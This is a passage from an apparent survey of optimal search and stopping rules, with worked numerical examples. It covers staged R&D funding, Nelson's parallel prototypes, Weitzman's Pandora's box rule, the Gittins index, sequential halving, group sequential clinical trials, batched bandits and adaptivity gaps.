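Recent models add further choices. In *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026), the planner must pay in advance for access to later stages, and so must also decide how far ahead to commit. In *Active Product Development* (2025), a developer whose work goes badly can restart from an earlier version. Before the product is viable, repeated setbacks lead the developer to give up, but once it is viable, the developer can learn from them and return to a working version.

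### Which stage should come first?

If the planner can choose the order, the stages that reveal most per unit of cost should come first. Suppose a device will be worth 30 if its sensor and motor both work. Testing the sensor costs 2, and it works with probability 0.5. Testing the motor costs 8, and it works with probability 0.8. The second component is tested only if the first works, so starting with the sensor costs 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 on average, while starting with the motor costs 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6. The chance of success is 40 per cent in either order, so the expected gain is 6 with the sensor first and 2.4 with the motor first.

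Missile engineers in Klein's cases followed a similar order, firing engines on the ground and running guidance systems on sleds before launching a complete missile. Some questions cannot be answered early in this way, because nobody can measure how reliably the parts work together until they exist.

The cut-off depends heavily on when information arrives. The following figures again use a cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 20.

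| When the planner learns the benefit | Start if the expected benefit is at least |
|---|---|
| Only after spending the full 10 | 3.8 |
| Gradually, as in the basic model | −10.4 |
| Entirely after spending the first 1 | −16.1 |

Roberts and Weitzman chose their assumption about gradual learning as a compromise between Klein, who thought that uncertainty falls faster than the remaining cost, and Scherer, who thought that it often falls more slowly. Their assumption still implies substantial early learning. When half the cost remains, the standard deviation has halved, so the first half of the spending removes three quarters of the variance.

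If Klein is right about a project, the planner should be very lenient at first and stricter later. For example, wind-tunnel tests on small models of an aircraft can remove much of the doubt at little cost. If Scherer is right, the planner should start a long project only if its expected benefit is at least close to its full cost, but should tolerate much worse prospects relative to the remaining cost when the project is nearly finished. Roberts and Weitzman found no simple formula for either case and calculated examples by computer.

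When a project consists of many identical, independent stages, spending half the budget removes half the variance. If a plan removes less than half the variance by that point, its most informative stages come late, and the planner should ask whether they could be done sooner.

### Uncertain costs and sudden breakthroughs

If the planner is risk-neutral and the costs of past stages don't help predict the costs of later ones, the rule depends only on a stage's expected cost. A stage that will cost either 5 or 15 with equal probability is equivalent to one that will cost 10, because the planner learns the actual cost only after spending the money.

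The second condition is doubtful. Suppose a project is certain to yield a benefit of 9, and its first stage is equally likely to cost 1 or 3. If the first stage costs 1, the rest will cost 4; if it costs 3, the rest will cost 12. The expected total cost is 10, so the project fails the rule. But a planner who pays for the first stage and continues only if it cost 1 gains 0.5 on average. Drezner and colleagues traced 83 weapons programmes and found that cost growth rose for a period in about four fifths of them, so an early overrun may well be followed by more.

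Roberts and Weitzman proved that the assumption of a normal distribution follows from two weaker conditions: the planner knows in advance how much uncertainty each stage will remove, and small amounts of information change beliefs only slightly. Research that can produce a sudden breakthrough violates the second condition, and they excluded such projects from their analysis.

Suppose a new approach has an even chance of being workable. Each stage costs 1 and, if the approach is workable, has a 20 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough worth 20. The first stage is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2, more than its cost, so the planner should pay for it. Each failure lowers the chance that the approach is workable, to 29 per cent after four failures and just under 25 per cent after five. The fifth stage is still worth 1.16, but a sixth would be worth only 0.99, less than its cost, so the planner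 should stop after five failures. Looking one stage ahead is enough here because another failure can only make the prospects worse, although the same method misled the engineer with the valves.

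## How should a budget be divided among several uncertain options?

A planner often has several rival designs for the same job and will use only one. A good result for one design makes the others less worth testing, so a separate stop-or-go rule for each design is not enough. The planner has to decide how many designs to test, in what order, and how much to spend on each.

### Building prototypes side by side

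Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, studied the case in which the planner tests all the designs at once. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he proposed running competing projects in the early, cheap stages of development and then continuing with the best one.

Suppose the planner must develop one of several designs that look equally good. Their true values are independent and normally distributed around the same average, with a standard deviation of 10. A prototype costs 2 and reveals a design's true value. The best of several prototyped designs is expected to exceed the average by the following amounts.

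| Prototypes | Expected lead of the best over the average | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 10 | 1.6 |

Building three prototypes is best, because a fourth would add 1.8 and cost 2. Building only one wastes money because the planner has nothing to choose between. Greater uncertainty justifies more prototypes, and with a standard deviation of 20 the best number is six. But the designs have to differ from one another. If half the variance comes from something they share, such as a new alloy, two prototypes gain 3.99 and cost 4, and building more would also lose money.

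Nelson's own example, from a 1961 article, was a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 probability of showing that the design is good, in which case finishing the aircraft costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, objected that Nelson had compared only plans that build every prototype at the same time. The plans in the last two rows of the table let the planner see some results before building more prototypes.

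| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90 | 58 | 148 |
| Two at once | 88 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| One at a time, up to three | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |
| Two at a time, until one is good | 81.3 | 51.3 | 132.5 |

Nelson concluded that the Air Force should build three prototypes at once. Building two first, and two more only if neither is good, is better still, provided there are at least four designs. The first pair includes a good design 64 per cent of the time, so the planner usually avoids paying for the second pair.

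The best batch size depends on how much delay costs. The planner should build one prototype at a time if a month's delay costs less than about $0.3 million, and four at a time if it costs $5 million. Scherer also criticised Nelson for treating this cost as fixed. A late project loses the benefits it would have produced in the meantime, so the more valuable the result, the more designs are worth testing in parallel. If there is a deadline, batches should grow as it approaches, because the planner pays for later batches only if the earlier ones fail. In one of Scherer's examples, each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the planner wants a 95 per cent chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan is to schedule 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 attempts in successive periods.

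Nelson recommended parallel development when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. RAND's description of Nelson's paper adds that early work must remove much of the uncertainty, a condition Klein also set for funding in stages. The atomic bomb met at least the first two conditions. Scherer recounts that in 1942 US officials backed five ways of producing the material for it, each expected to cost about $100 million. Their ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but officials cancelled the production plant less than a year later.

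Parallel work has another drawback when one test can improve the next. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, point out that designers who test in parallel finish sooner but need more tests, because they cannot learn from one before starting another. Nelson's conditions are also hard to turn into a firm policy. Drezner (1992), in *The Nature and Role of Prototyping in Weapon System Development*, reviewed past programmes and found that they varied too widely to support any general criteria for when to build prototypes.

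### Which option should the planner inspect first?

A planner who has time can do better by testing designs one at a time. With an unlimited supply of the designs in the first example, the planner should keep building prototypes until one beats the average by at least 4.9. This takes 3.2 prototypes on average and gains 4.9 after costs, twice as much as building three at once.

When the options differ, the planner must also choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best one for a planner who pays to inspect each option, can go back to any option already inspected, and takes only one in the end. Each option has a reservation value z, which solves

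E[ max(X − z, 0) ] = cost of inspection,

where X is the option's unknown value. A planner who already has something worth z is indifferent between stopping and inspecting that option. Weitzman's rule is to inspect options from the highest z to the lowest, and to stop once the best find exceeds every remaining z.

Suppose option A is worth 100 with probability 0.2 and option B is worth 50 with probability 0.8. Each is otherwise worth nothing, and each costs 5 to inspect. For A, 0.2 × (100 − z) = 5, so z is 75. For B, 0.8 × (50 − z) = 5, so z is 43.75. The planner should start with A because its z is higher, even though inspecting A alone would gain only 15 on average and inspecting B alone would gain 35. If A turns out to be worth 100, the planner stops. If not, the planner inspects B. The expected gain is −5 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 35 = 43.

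Starting with B gives 42. The planner should inspect A even after finding 50 in B, so that order always costs 10. Starting with A saves the cost of inspecting B one time in five. A risky option belongs early because a high outcome may end the search. Its low outcomes do not affect its place in the order, since z depends only on outcomes above z. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) found that a similar principle, settling high-stakes choices early, explains results in several other selection problems.

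The order makes little difference here, and in Weitzman's own example the two orders are worth 56.3 and 55.9. But it can matter much more: Scully and Terenin (2025) note in *The Gittins Index* that a planner who always picks the option with the largest immediate expected improvement can fall arbitrarily far short of the best result.

Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, describe a short modern proof of Weitzman's rule. The proof can be framed as a deal with a backer, who pays every inspection cost and in return receives any amount by which the chosen option's value X exceeds its z. The planner keeps the rest, which is the smaller of X and z. By the definition of z, the backer breaks even on average if the planner always takes an inspected option that beats its own z, and loses money otherwise. Since the backer never profits on average, no plan can be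 worth more than the expected maximum of these capped values across all options.

Weitzman's rule reaches that limit. The planner inspects options in descending order of z, so when one turns out to be worth more than its z, no uninspected option has a higher z. The planner therefore takes it, and the backer breaks even. In the example, the capped values are 75 with probability 0.2 for A and 43.75 with probability 0.8 for B, so their expected maximum is 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 43.75 = 43.

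### When the planner can skip the inspection

The proof fails if the planner may take an option without inspecting it, because the planner then keeps the option's full average value and the backer is not involved. In the example, a planner who finds nothing in A should take B without inspecting it, which raises the expected gain from 43 to 47.

Being able to take an option without inspecting it can also change the best order of inspection. Suppose option C is worth 60 or 100 with equal odds and costs 5 to inspect, while option D is worth 120 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing, and costs 7 to inspect. Their reservation values are 90 and 85, so Weitzman's rule starts with C and gains 77.5 on average. Inspecting D first, and taking C without inspection if D is worth nothing, gains 81 on average. C is a good fallback without inspection because its average value is 80.

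No simple ranking fixes the rule. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that the best order of inspection and the best stopping point can both differ from Weitzman's. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) describes an example of Doval's in which the value found in the first of three options determines which of the other two to inspect next. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022) proves that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. It also shows how to get as close to the best plan as one likes in reasonable time. A simpler approach is to decide in advance which options to inspect before taking them. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, the best plan of this kind always achieves at least 80 per cent of the highest possible expected gain.

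Weitzman also left out research that a planner pays for in stages and can abandon partway, which he thought very hard to model well. Later researchers extended his rule to this case, as long as the planner must complete every stage before using an option. Each option gets a new reservation value after each stage, and the planner works on whichever option has the highest value. Suppose a first test of option A costs 1 and rules it out half the time, and finishing the inspection costs another 4. A's reservation value rises from 75 to 85, because the planner avoids the second payment half the time. If A passes the test, the value rises to 90.

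All these calculations require the planner to know the probabilities. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) drops that assumption and looks for the search plan with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much less the plan gains than someone who knew every option's value would gain.

### When every trial also earns something

In Weitzman's model, the searcher receives no reward until the search ends. A doctor choosing between two treatments, by contrast, may help each patient while also learning how well the treatment works. William Thompson studied this problem in 1933, and *Sequential Analysis* credits Herbert Robbins with introducing its general form, the multi-armed bandit problem, in 1952. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler must repeatedly choose which of several machines to play without knowing their payouts.

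The simplest approach is to spend part of the budget testing the options and the rest on the one that did best. In a 1963 model by Frank Anscombe, doctors test two treatments on pairs of patients and give the apparent winner to everyone else. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, and the average difference within a pair is half its standard deviation. The best trial then uses about 24 pairs. On average, about 31 patients receive the worse treatment, 24 during the trial and 7 because the trial sometimes picks the wrong treatment.

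Doctors can also let each result guide the next treatment. Kundu, Jha and Bhandari (2025), in *Adjusting SPRT for an Asymptotically Efficient Procedure with Finite Number of Applications*, adapted Wald's test to do this. Each new patient receives the treatment that more patients have had so far if the likelihood ratio suggests it is the better one, and the other treatment if not. The expected number of patients on the worse treatment stays below a fixed limit, however many patients there are. This requires doctors to know how patients respond to the better and the worse treatment, and to be unsure only which is which. Kundu and colleagues report that in earlier work without this knowledge, the expected number on the worse treatment grew with the logarithm of the total number of patients.

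### The Gittins index

In the 1970s John Gittins found an exact solution for any number of independent options when later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Scully and Terenin repeat a story about a well-known mathematician who was told of a solution and replied that the problem, by its nature, could not be solved.

An option's Gittins index is the steady payment that would make the gambler indifferent between taking the payment forever and trying the option with the right to switch to the payment later. The best policy is to play the option with the highest index each time and update its index after each result.

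Suppose a machine is equally likely to pay 1 on every play or never pay at all, and a reward next period is worth 0.9 of the same reward now. Accepting a steady payment of λ per play is worth λ/(1 − 0.9), or 10λ. Trying the machine is worth 10 if it pays and 0.9 × 10λ if it does not, because the gambler then switches to the steady payment. The two choices are worth the same when 10λ = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9λ, which gives an index of 0.91. The gambler should therefore try this machine before accepting a certain 0.9 per play, even though its average payout is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.5, the index falls to 0.67, because learning whether the machine pays is worth less when future rewards count for less.

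A single trial does not establish how well a real treatment works. If a new treatment's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its index at a discount factor of 0.9 is about 0.70. The index rises to 0.80 after one success and falls to 0.50 after one failure. A doctor whose existing treatment works 60 per cent of the time should therefore try the new one, but abandon it permanently if the first patient does not respond. The new treatment may well be better, but the expected benefit of finding out is too small to justify the expected loss from further trials.

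Richard Weber's 1992 proof that the policy is best resembles the argument for Weitzman's rule. Suppose the owner charges a fee for each play, initially equal to the machine's index, so that a gambler who plays well just breaks even. If bad results push a machine's index below its fee, the owner lowers the fee to match, but if good results raise the index, the fee stays the same. Under these fees, no policy can have expected rewards greater than its expected fees. Because each machine's fee never rises, playing one machine does not change the fees on the others, and early payments count for more, the gambler pays the most in total by always choosing the machine with the highest fee. A gambler who follows the index does this and also breaks even, so no other policy can earn more.

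Weitzman's reservation value is a special case of the Gittins index, for an option that reveals its full value at once. Both require valuing each option separately, which isn't possible in several common situations.

When switching between options costs money, a single number for each option isn't enough to determine the right choice, because the choice also depends on which option the firm is already using. Suppose a firm can use either a safe machine that pays a certain 0.85 or the uncertain machine, which pays 1 or nothing. If switching is free, the firm should try the uncertain machine. If switching costs 0.5, a firm already using the safe machine should stay, since staying is worth 8.5 and trying the other is worth 8.1. A firm that starts at the uncertain machine should try it, which is worth 8.6.

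The index can also rank options badly when they are related, because it counts only what an option itself can earn. Suppose exactly one of ten machines pays 1 on every play and the rest pay nothing. A one-period test reveals which machine pays but earns nothing itself, so its index is zero. Yet running the test first is worth 9, while trying the machines one by one is worth about 6.5. Scully and Terenin still recommend the index as a practical guide. In experiments on finding the highest point of an unknown function, where nearby points have similar values, a version of it matched or beat most other methods.

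The rule also fails when several trials run at once. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each batch of up to two inspections has a setup cost of 10. One option is worth 100 with probability 0.1, another is certain to be worth 9, and each costs a further 1 to inspect. Inspecting them together gains 6.1 on average. A third option is certain to be worth 100 but costs 91 to inspect, and it falls between the other two in Weitzman's order. Every batch made of neighbours in that order loses money on average. The first two options are profitable together because the certain 9 is available when the gamble fails, and their separate reservation values don't reflect this.

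### Dropping the worse half

Sometimes the planner has a fixed number of trials, earns nothing from them, and cares only about choosing well at the end. Scherer mentions that in 1934, during the search that led to nylon, DuPont made 81 compounds and took five of them into further experiments. Sequential halving, which Zohar Karnin and colleagues published in 2013, is a precise rule for this kind of elimination. As *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) describes it, the planner divides the trials equally among rounds, shares each round's trials equally among the surviving options, and drops the worse half after each round.

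With 8 options and 24 trials, there are three rounds of eight trials. Each option gets one trial in the first round, the four survivors get two each in the second, and the last two get four each in the third, for a total of seven each. Dividing the budget equally would have given each option three.

How much halving helps depends on the options. Suppose the best option beats the second by one standard deviation of a single result, and the other six are so poor that they drop out at once. Giving every option three trials would pick the wrong one 11 per cent of the time. Halving reduces this to 8 per cent if the planner judges the final on its own eight trials, and to 3 per cent if the planner also counts the finalists' earlier results. If instead the other seven options are all equally good, one standard deviation below the best, halving has almost no advantage. It finds the best option 66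 per cent of the time when the planner judges each round on its own results, compared with 63 per cent for three trials each. The first round eliminates the best option 18 per cent of the time, because a single trial of each option is a poor guide when all seven rivals are this close.

*Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) proves that with n options and T trials, the chance of choosing an option more than ε worse than the best is at most

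3 log₂n × exp( −ε²T / (32 n log₂n) ).

The error therefore shrinks exponentially as the budget grows, but the bound is very loose. With 8 options and 24 trials, it is above 1 for every ε it covers, so it places no limit on the error. For an ε of 0.5, it guarantees an error below 5 per cent only after about 16,000 trials.

No other method can do much better on every problem. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that for any method there are problems on which the error falls no faster than exp(−T/(H log n)), ignoring constants. H measures the problem's difficulty, which grows as the gaps between the options shrink. Researchers had long assumed that some method could achieve exp(−T/H). Based on such results, *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) describes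 sequential halving as almost optimal.

Recent versions relax some of its restrictions. The planner has to know the budget in advance to divide it into rounds, but can stop the method in *Box Thirding* (2026) at any time. The version in *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) gives eliminated options no more trials but lets the planner choose one of them at the end, which guards against an unlucky final round. The planner can also give options with noisier results more of each round's trials, much as Wald measured the noisier of two quantities more often.

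Engineers use halving to tune machine-learning models. They train a model briefly under many different settings, drop the worse half, and train the rest for longer. This can eliminate a setting that learns slowly at first but would finish best. Tuning also suits the other methods in this section. Dughmi and colleagues give it as an example of costly search, and Scully and Terenin describe it as a standard use of the function-searching methods they apply the index to.

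### Matching the method to the problem

The four methods make different assumptions about what a trial costs, what it earns and how the process ends.

| Method | Cost of a trial | Reward during learning | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson's parallel paths | The price of a prototype; waiting is also costly | None | Develop the best prototype |
| Weitzman's rule | A known fee, which can differ between options | None | Take the best option inspected |
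| Gittins index | The reward another option would have earned | The option's usual reward | None; the planner can switch at any time |
| Sequential halving | One unit of a fixed budget | None | Take the last survivor |

The most serious mistake is to misjudge whether the rewards earned during learning matter. Sequential halving ignores those rewards, so it would give the first eight patients eight different treatments, however poor some looked beforehand. The index can weight them too heavily for someone choosing a treatment for a whole country. At a discount factor of 0.9, it can lead them to abandon a promising treatment after one failure, because it gives a lot of weight to the next few patients and hardly any to the millions who come later.

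Nelson, Weitzman and Karnin all assume that the planner needs only one winner. Scully and Terenin show that a planner who needs a fixed number of winners should still inspect options in order of Weitzman's index, and continue until there are enough. But sometimes every success is worth having, as when a company can sell several new drugs. Scherer simulated this case by throwing darts at random at a board with 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few very large. At $6,000 a throw, a player with perfect aim would have thrown 22 darts on average. With random aim, 50 throws gave the highest profit, though luck strongly affected that figure. Profits from real innovations are just as uneven. In the samples Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 per cent of the total.

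## How many decision points are enough?

Wald's test, Weitzman's rule and the Gittins index all let the decision-maker reconsider after every result, which is often impossible in practice. Suppose investigators recruit 100 patients a month for ten months and must wait six months to see whether each patient has recovered. By the time they have the first 400 results, they have recruited all 1,000 patients. Stopping then would shorten the trial but would not reduce the number of patients recruited. Waiting for each result before treating the next patient would take 500 years for 1,000 patients.

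Weapons testing, where Wald's theory began, has similar problems. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) found that the US Department of Defense used sequential methods too little. Its planners often fix the number of test runs, and the conditions for each, early. The next run can start before the last one has been scored, and the people involved may disagree about how a run went. Reviews also cost money, and a planner with a deadline may have to run work in parallel, as Nelson proposed for prototypes. Planners therefore need to know how much they lose by reviewing only a few times.

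### Tests with a few planned looks

The table below is for trials that test a drug for benefit and have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of the planned size. The looks are equally spaced and include the final analysis. The thresholds are Pocock's or O'Brien and Fleming's, which keep the false-alarm rate at 2.5 per cent. All figures are percentages of the fixed sample size, and the averages assume that the drug has the planned benefit. The figures don't depend on the size of that benefit, because planning for a smaller one lengthens every design in the same proportion.

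| Planned looks | Pocock, average | Pocock, maximum | O'Brien–Fleming, average | O'Brien–Fleming, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 78 | 110 | 85 | 101 |
| 3 | 72 | 115 | 80 | 102 |
| 5 | 68 | 121 | 75 | 103 |
| 10 | 67 | 127 | 72 | 104 |

With two looks and Pocock's threshold, for example, each half of the trial uses 55 per cent of the fixed sample. The trial stops at the halfway look 59 per cent of the time, so the average sample size is 55 + 0.41 × 55, or 78 per cent of the fixed sample.

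Wald's test with the same error rates would use about 57 per cent of the fixed sample size on average, ignoring overshoot. A single look at the halfway point therefore achieves about half of the possible saving, and four looks before the final analysis achieve almost three quarters. Going from five looks to ten saves less than two further percentage points on average and makes the longest possible trial longer.

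If looks are expensive, the best number is smaller still. A trial with Pocock's threshold has an average of 2.8 looks if five are planned and 5.2 if ten are planned. Five planned looks give the lowest average total cost if each look costs 2 per cent as much as the whole fixed-sample trial, and three are best if each costs 5 per cent. Ten planned looks are better than five only if each costs less than about 0.8 per cent.

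These savings depend on the drug working. If it does not, a trial that can stop early only for benefit will usually run to its maximum. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* calculates that a three-look trial with Pocock's threshold then averages 114 per cent of the fixed sample. Adding a lower threshold, at which the committee gives up on the drug, avoids much of this extra sampling. According to *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation* (Jennison, 2024), trials with planned looks typically average about 60 to 70 per cent of the fixed sample.

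### Three stages can match Wald's test, eventually

Gary Lorden proved in 1983 that three stages are enough for a test to match Wald's asymptotically, meaning that the ratio of their average sample sizes approaches one as the error probabilities go to zero.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that two stages are enough if both hypotheses take equally long to confirm. The first stage is slightly longer than the average run of Wald's test. When the error probabilities are tiny, this stage is long enough that chance variation is small compared with the accumulated evidence. The evidence has therefore almost always passed one of Wald's thresholds by the end of the stage. If it hasn't, the investigator continues to the full fixed sample size.

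A staged test needs three stages to match Wald's sequential test when one hypothesis takes longer to confirm than the other. If alpha is 1 in 100 million and beta is 1 in 100, Wald's thresholds are about 18.4 and −4.6. When each observation is equally informative under both hypotheses, confirming the hypothesis with the 18.4 threshold takes about four times as long as confirming the other. The investigator therefore plans one stage to confirm each hypothesis and keeps a third for runs that are still undecided. Lorden proved that no two-stage test can match Wald's in this case, even though the third stage adds almost nothing to the average number of observations.

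He also found a three-stage test for cases where the true value is unknown. After the first stage, the investigator estimates that value and uses the estimate to set the length of the second. The test matches the best possible average sample size over a range of true values, including those between the hypotheses, where Wald's test does badly.

"Asymptotically" does not specify how small the error probabilities must be. The next table is for a simple two-stage test between two normal means with equal error probabilities. The test allots half of each error probability to each stage, and its first stage has the length that minimizes the average sample size.

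| Each error probability | Two-stage test, % of fixed sample | Wald's test, % of fixed sample | Excess over Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 49 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 36 | 62% |
| 1 in a million | 49 | 31 | 59% |
| 1 in 10¹² | 42 | 28 | 50% |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 31 | 25 | 24% |

Splitting the error probabilities in half is wasteful when they are 5 per cent, but when they are one in a million it adds at most about 5 per cent to the average sample size. Convergence is slow mainly because the first stage must be long enough to allow for unfavourable random variation in the data, and that allowance shrinks very slowly as a share of the total.

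*3-stage and 4-stage tests with deterministic stage sizes and non-iid data* (Xing and Fellouris, 2022) found much the same with more refined designs. For normal data, the four-stage test needed up to 50 per cent more observations on average than Wald's when the first hypothesis was true, and the three-stage test needed substantially more. Lorden's theorem is therefore a poor guide to the size of the loss in an ordinary trial.

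Staged tests have one advantage that does not depend on this limit, which is that their last stage caps how long they can run when the truth lies between the hypotheses. In Xing and Fellouris's calculations with error probabilities of 1 in 10,000, both staged tests needed far fewer observations than Wald's test in that case.

### Choosing treatments in batches

In the bandit problem, where each patient's treatment also provides evidence, a few reviews can come close to continuous learning. In *Batched bandit problems* (2015), Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues studied two treatments given in a fixed number of batches. Doctors split each batch evenly between the treatments until a review shows that one is clearly better, then give that one to everyone else. If neither is clearly better by the last batch, everyone in it gets the treatment with the higher average result so far, because further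 evidence would come too late to help anyone.

A better plan has lower regret, which is the total benefit lost by not giving everyone the better treatment. Suppose T patients are treated in two batches, with t in the first, and benefits are measured in standard deviations of a single result. If the treatments differ by about 1, the regret from the first batch is roughly t. If they differ by only about 1/√t, the first batch cannot reliably show which is better, and the remaining patients may all get the wrong one, for a regret of roughly T/√t. The worst-case regret is smallest when these two amounts are equal, which gives t = T^(2/3).

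With three batches and reviews after t and u patients, the batches add regret of about t, u/√t and T/√u. Setting these equal gives t = T^(4/7) and u = T^(6/7). For a million patients, the reviews come after about 2,700 and 139,000. The table gives the worst-case regret for a million patients, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
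| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| One per patient | 1,000 |

Perchet and colleagues proved that, for T patients, about log₂(log T) batches are enough to reach the same rate as full adaptivity. That is about four batches for a million patients, and multiplying the number of patients by a thousand would add less than one batch.

The batches have to grow, however. With five equal batches, the first would contain 200,000 patients, and 100,000 of them would get the worse treatment even if the other was obviously better. Drug trials often analyze their data at equal intervals. This is reasonable when the aim is to find out reliably which treatment is better, but when the aim is to treat everyone well, it can leave many more patients than necessary with the worse treatment.

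In simulations with normal data and between 10,000 and 40,000 patients, Perchet and colleagues found that their method, using five batches of increasing size, had lower regret than a standard bandit method that used about 50. They add that in a medical study that measures results six months after treatment, their method would take a year and a half, while the standard one could need 56 batches and take 28 years.

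*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the result to any number of treatments. It also covers the harder goal of nearly matching full adaptivity on easy problems as well as in the worst case. On an easy problem, where one treatment is far better, a doctor who learns from every patient can switch after a handful, while a doctor with five batches must finish the first before switching. Nearly matching full adaptivity on both kinds of problem takes a number of batches proportional to log T, which is about 14 for a million patients. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives limits on regret for any number of batches, and covers problems in which the options are related or an opponent chooses the rewards.

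### The adaptivity gap

The adaptivity gap measures how much a planner can lose by fixing a plan in advance. It is the largest ratio, over all instances of a problem, between the value of the best adaptive policy and that of the best non-adaptive one. Brian Dean, Michel Goemans and Jan Vondrák introduced it in 2004 for the stochastic knapsack, in which a planner packs items of known value and uncertain size into a limited space and learns each item's size only after packing it.

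The same problem arises when a department chooses projects of known value and uncertain cost. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, concentrate on the harsher version, in which going over budget forfeits everything. They proved that the adaptivity gap in this version lies between 2 and 8.47. They also found that a single look at how much of the budget is left can multiply the value of the best fixed plan by at most 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69.

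One look can gain almost that much, as in the following example. A department has a budget of 100. Its main project is worth 100 and costs between 45 and 50. The department can add one of five smaller projects, whose costs are certain. The table shows the best addition for each cost of the main project.

| Cost of main project | Probability | Cost of best addition | Value of best addition |
|---|---|---|---|
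| 45 | 0.5 | 55 | 100 |
| 46 | 0.1 | 54 | 66.7 |
| 47 | 0.1 | 53 | 42.9 |
| 48 | 0.1 | 52 | 25 |
| 49 | 0.1 | 51 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 0.1 | none | 0 |

Every sensible fixed plan has an expected value of 100. The main project alone is worth 100. Adding the project that costs 55 raises the total to 200, but the budget covers both only half the time. Adding the one that costs 54 raises the total to 166.7, with a 60 per cent chance of staying within budget, and adding any one of the others also gives an expected value of 100. Two of the smaller projects together always cost more than 100.

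If the department can check the cost of the main project before choosing an addition, it never overspends. The expected value is then 100 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × (66.7 + 42.9 + 25 + 11.1), or about 165, so a single check multiplies the value by 1.65.

We can get closer to the limit by keeping the 0.5 chance of the lowest cost and dividing the other half among more and more possible costs. Let F be the probability that the main project costs no more than a given amount. The matching addition has value 100 × (1/F − 1), which keeps every fixed plan at 100. With one look, the expected value is 100 times the sum, over all possible costs, of each cost's probability divided by its F. The lowest cost contributes 0.5/0.5 = 1 to this sum, and the rest together approach the area under the curve 1/F between 0.5 and 1, which is ln 2. Barak and Talgam-Cohen proved that any other instance can be turned into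 this form without reducing the ratio, so no instance does better.

### What further looks add

In that example, the department has nothing more to learn after one look. Barak and Talgam-Cohen's proof that the full gap is at least 2 uses a different kind of instance, with many projects that are each worth 1 and equally likely to cost almost nothing or almost the whole budget. The exact costs are chosen so that an expensive project still fits after any number of cheap ones, but nothing fits after an expensive one.

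A fixed plan of one project is worth 1. A plan of two is worth 2 if the first is cheap and nothing otherwise, so it is also worth 1 on average, and longer plans are worth less. A department that checks after every project can continue until one turns out expensive, which is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2, on average. With only one check the average is 1.5, with two it is 1.75 and with three it is 1.875, so each extra check halves the shortfall from 2.

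The upper limit of 8.47 comes from a simple fixed plan, which ranks projects by value per unit of expected cost and takes them from the top until their total expected cost is half the budget. The benchmark is the value of filling the whole budget in the same order if every project cost exactly its average, with part of the last project included if necessary. No adaptive policy can average more than twice this benchmark. The plan's projects are worth at least half the benchmark, and they stay within budget at least half the time, because a cost that averages half the budget can exceed the whole budget at most half the time. The plan therefore averages at least a quarter of the benchmark, and so at least an eighth of the best adaptive value. Expected costs rarely add up to exactly half the budget, and allowing for this weakens the guarantee from 8 to 8.47.

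Nobody knows where between 2 and 8.47 the true gap lies, but one look is not always enough. In some instances full adaptivity achieves about twice the value of the best fixed plan, while one look achieves at most 1.69 times the fixed plan's value, so full adaptivity sometimes beats one look by at least 18 per cent. Barak and Talgam-Cohen also proved that a limited number of looks guarantees a value within a factor of about 6.44 of full adaptivity. The number of looks needed depends on how close to 6.44 the planner wants to be, but not on how many items there are.

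### When a few looks are not enough

The knapsack's gap has a fixed upper limit however many items there are, but some problems have no such limit. In stochastic probing, a planner probes some items to learn their values and then keeps some of those. Separate constraints determine which items the planner may probe together and which it may keep together.

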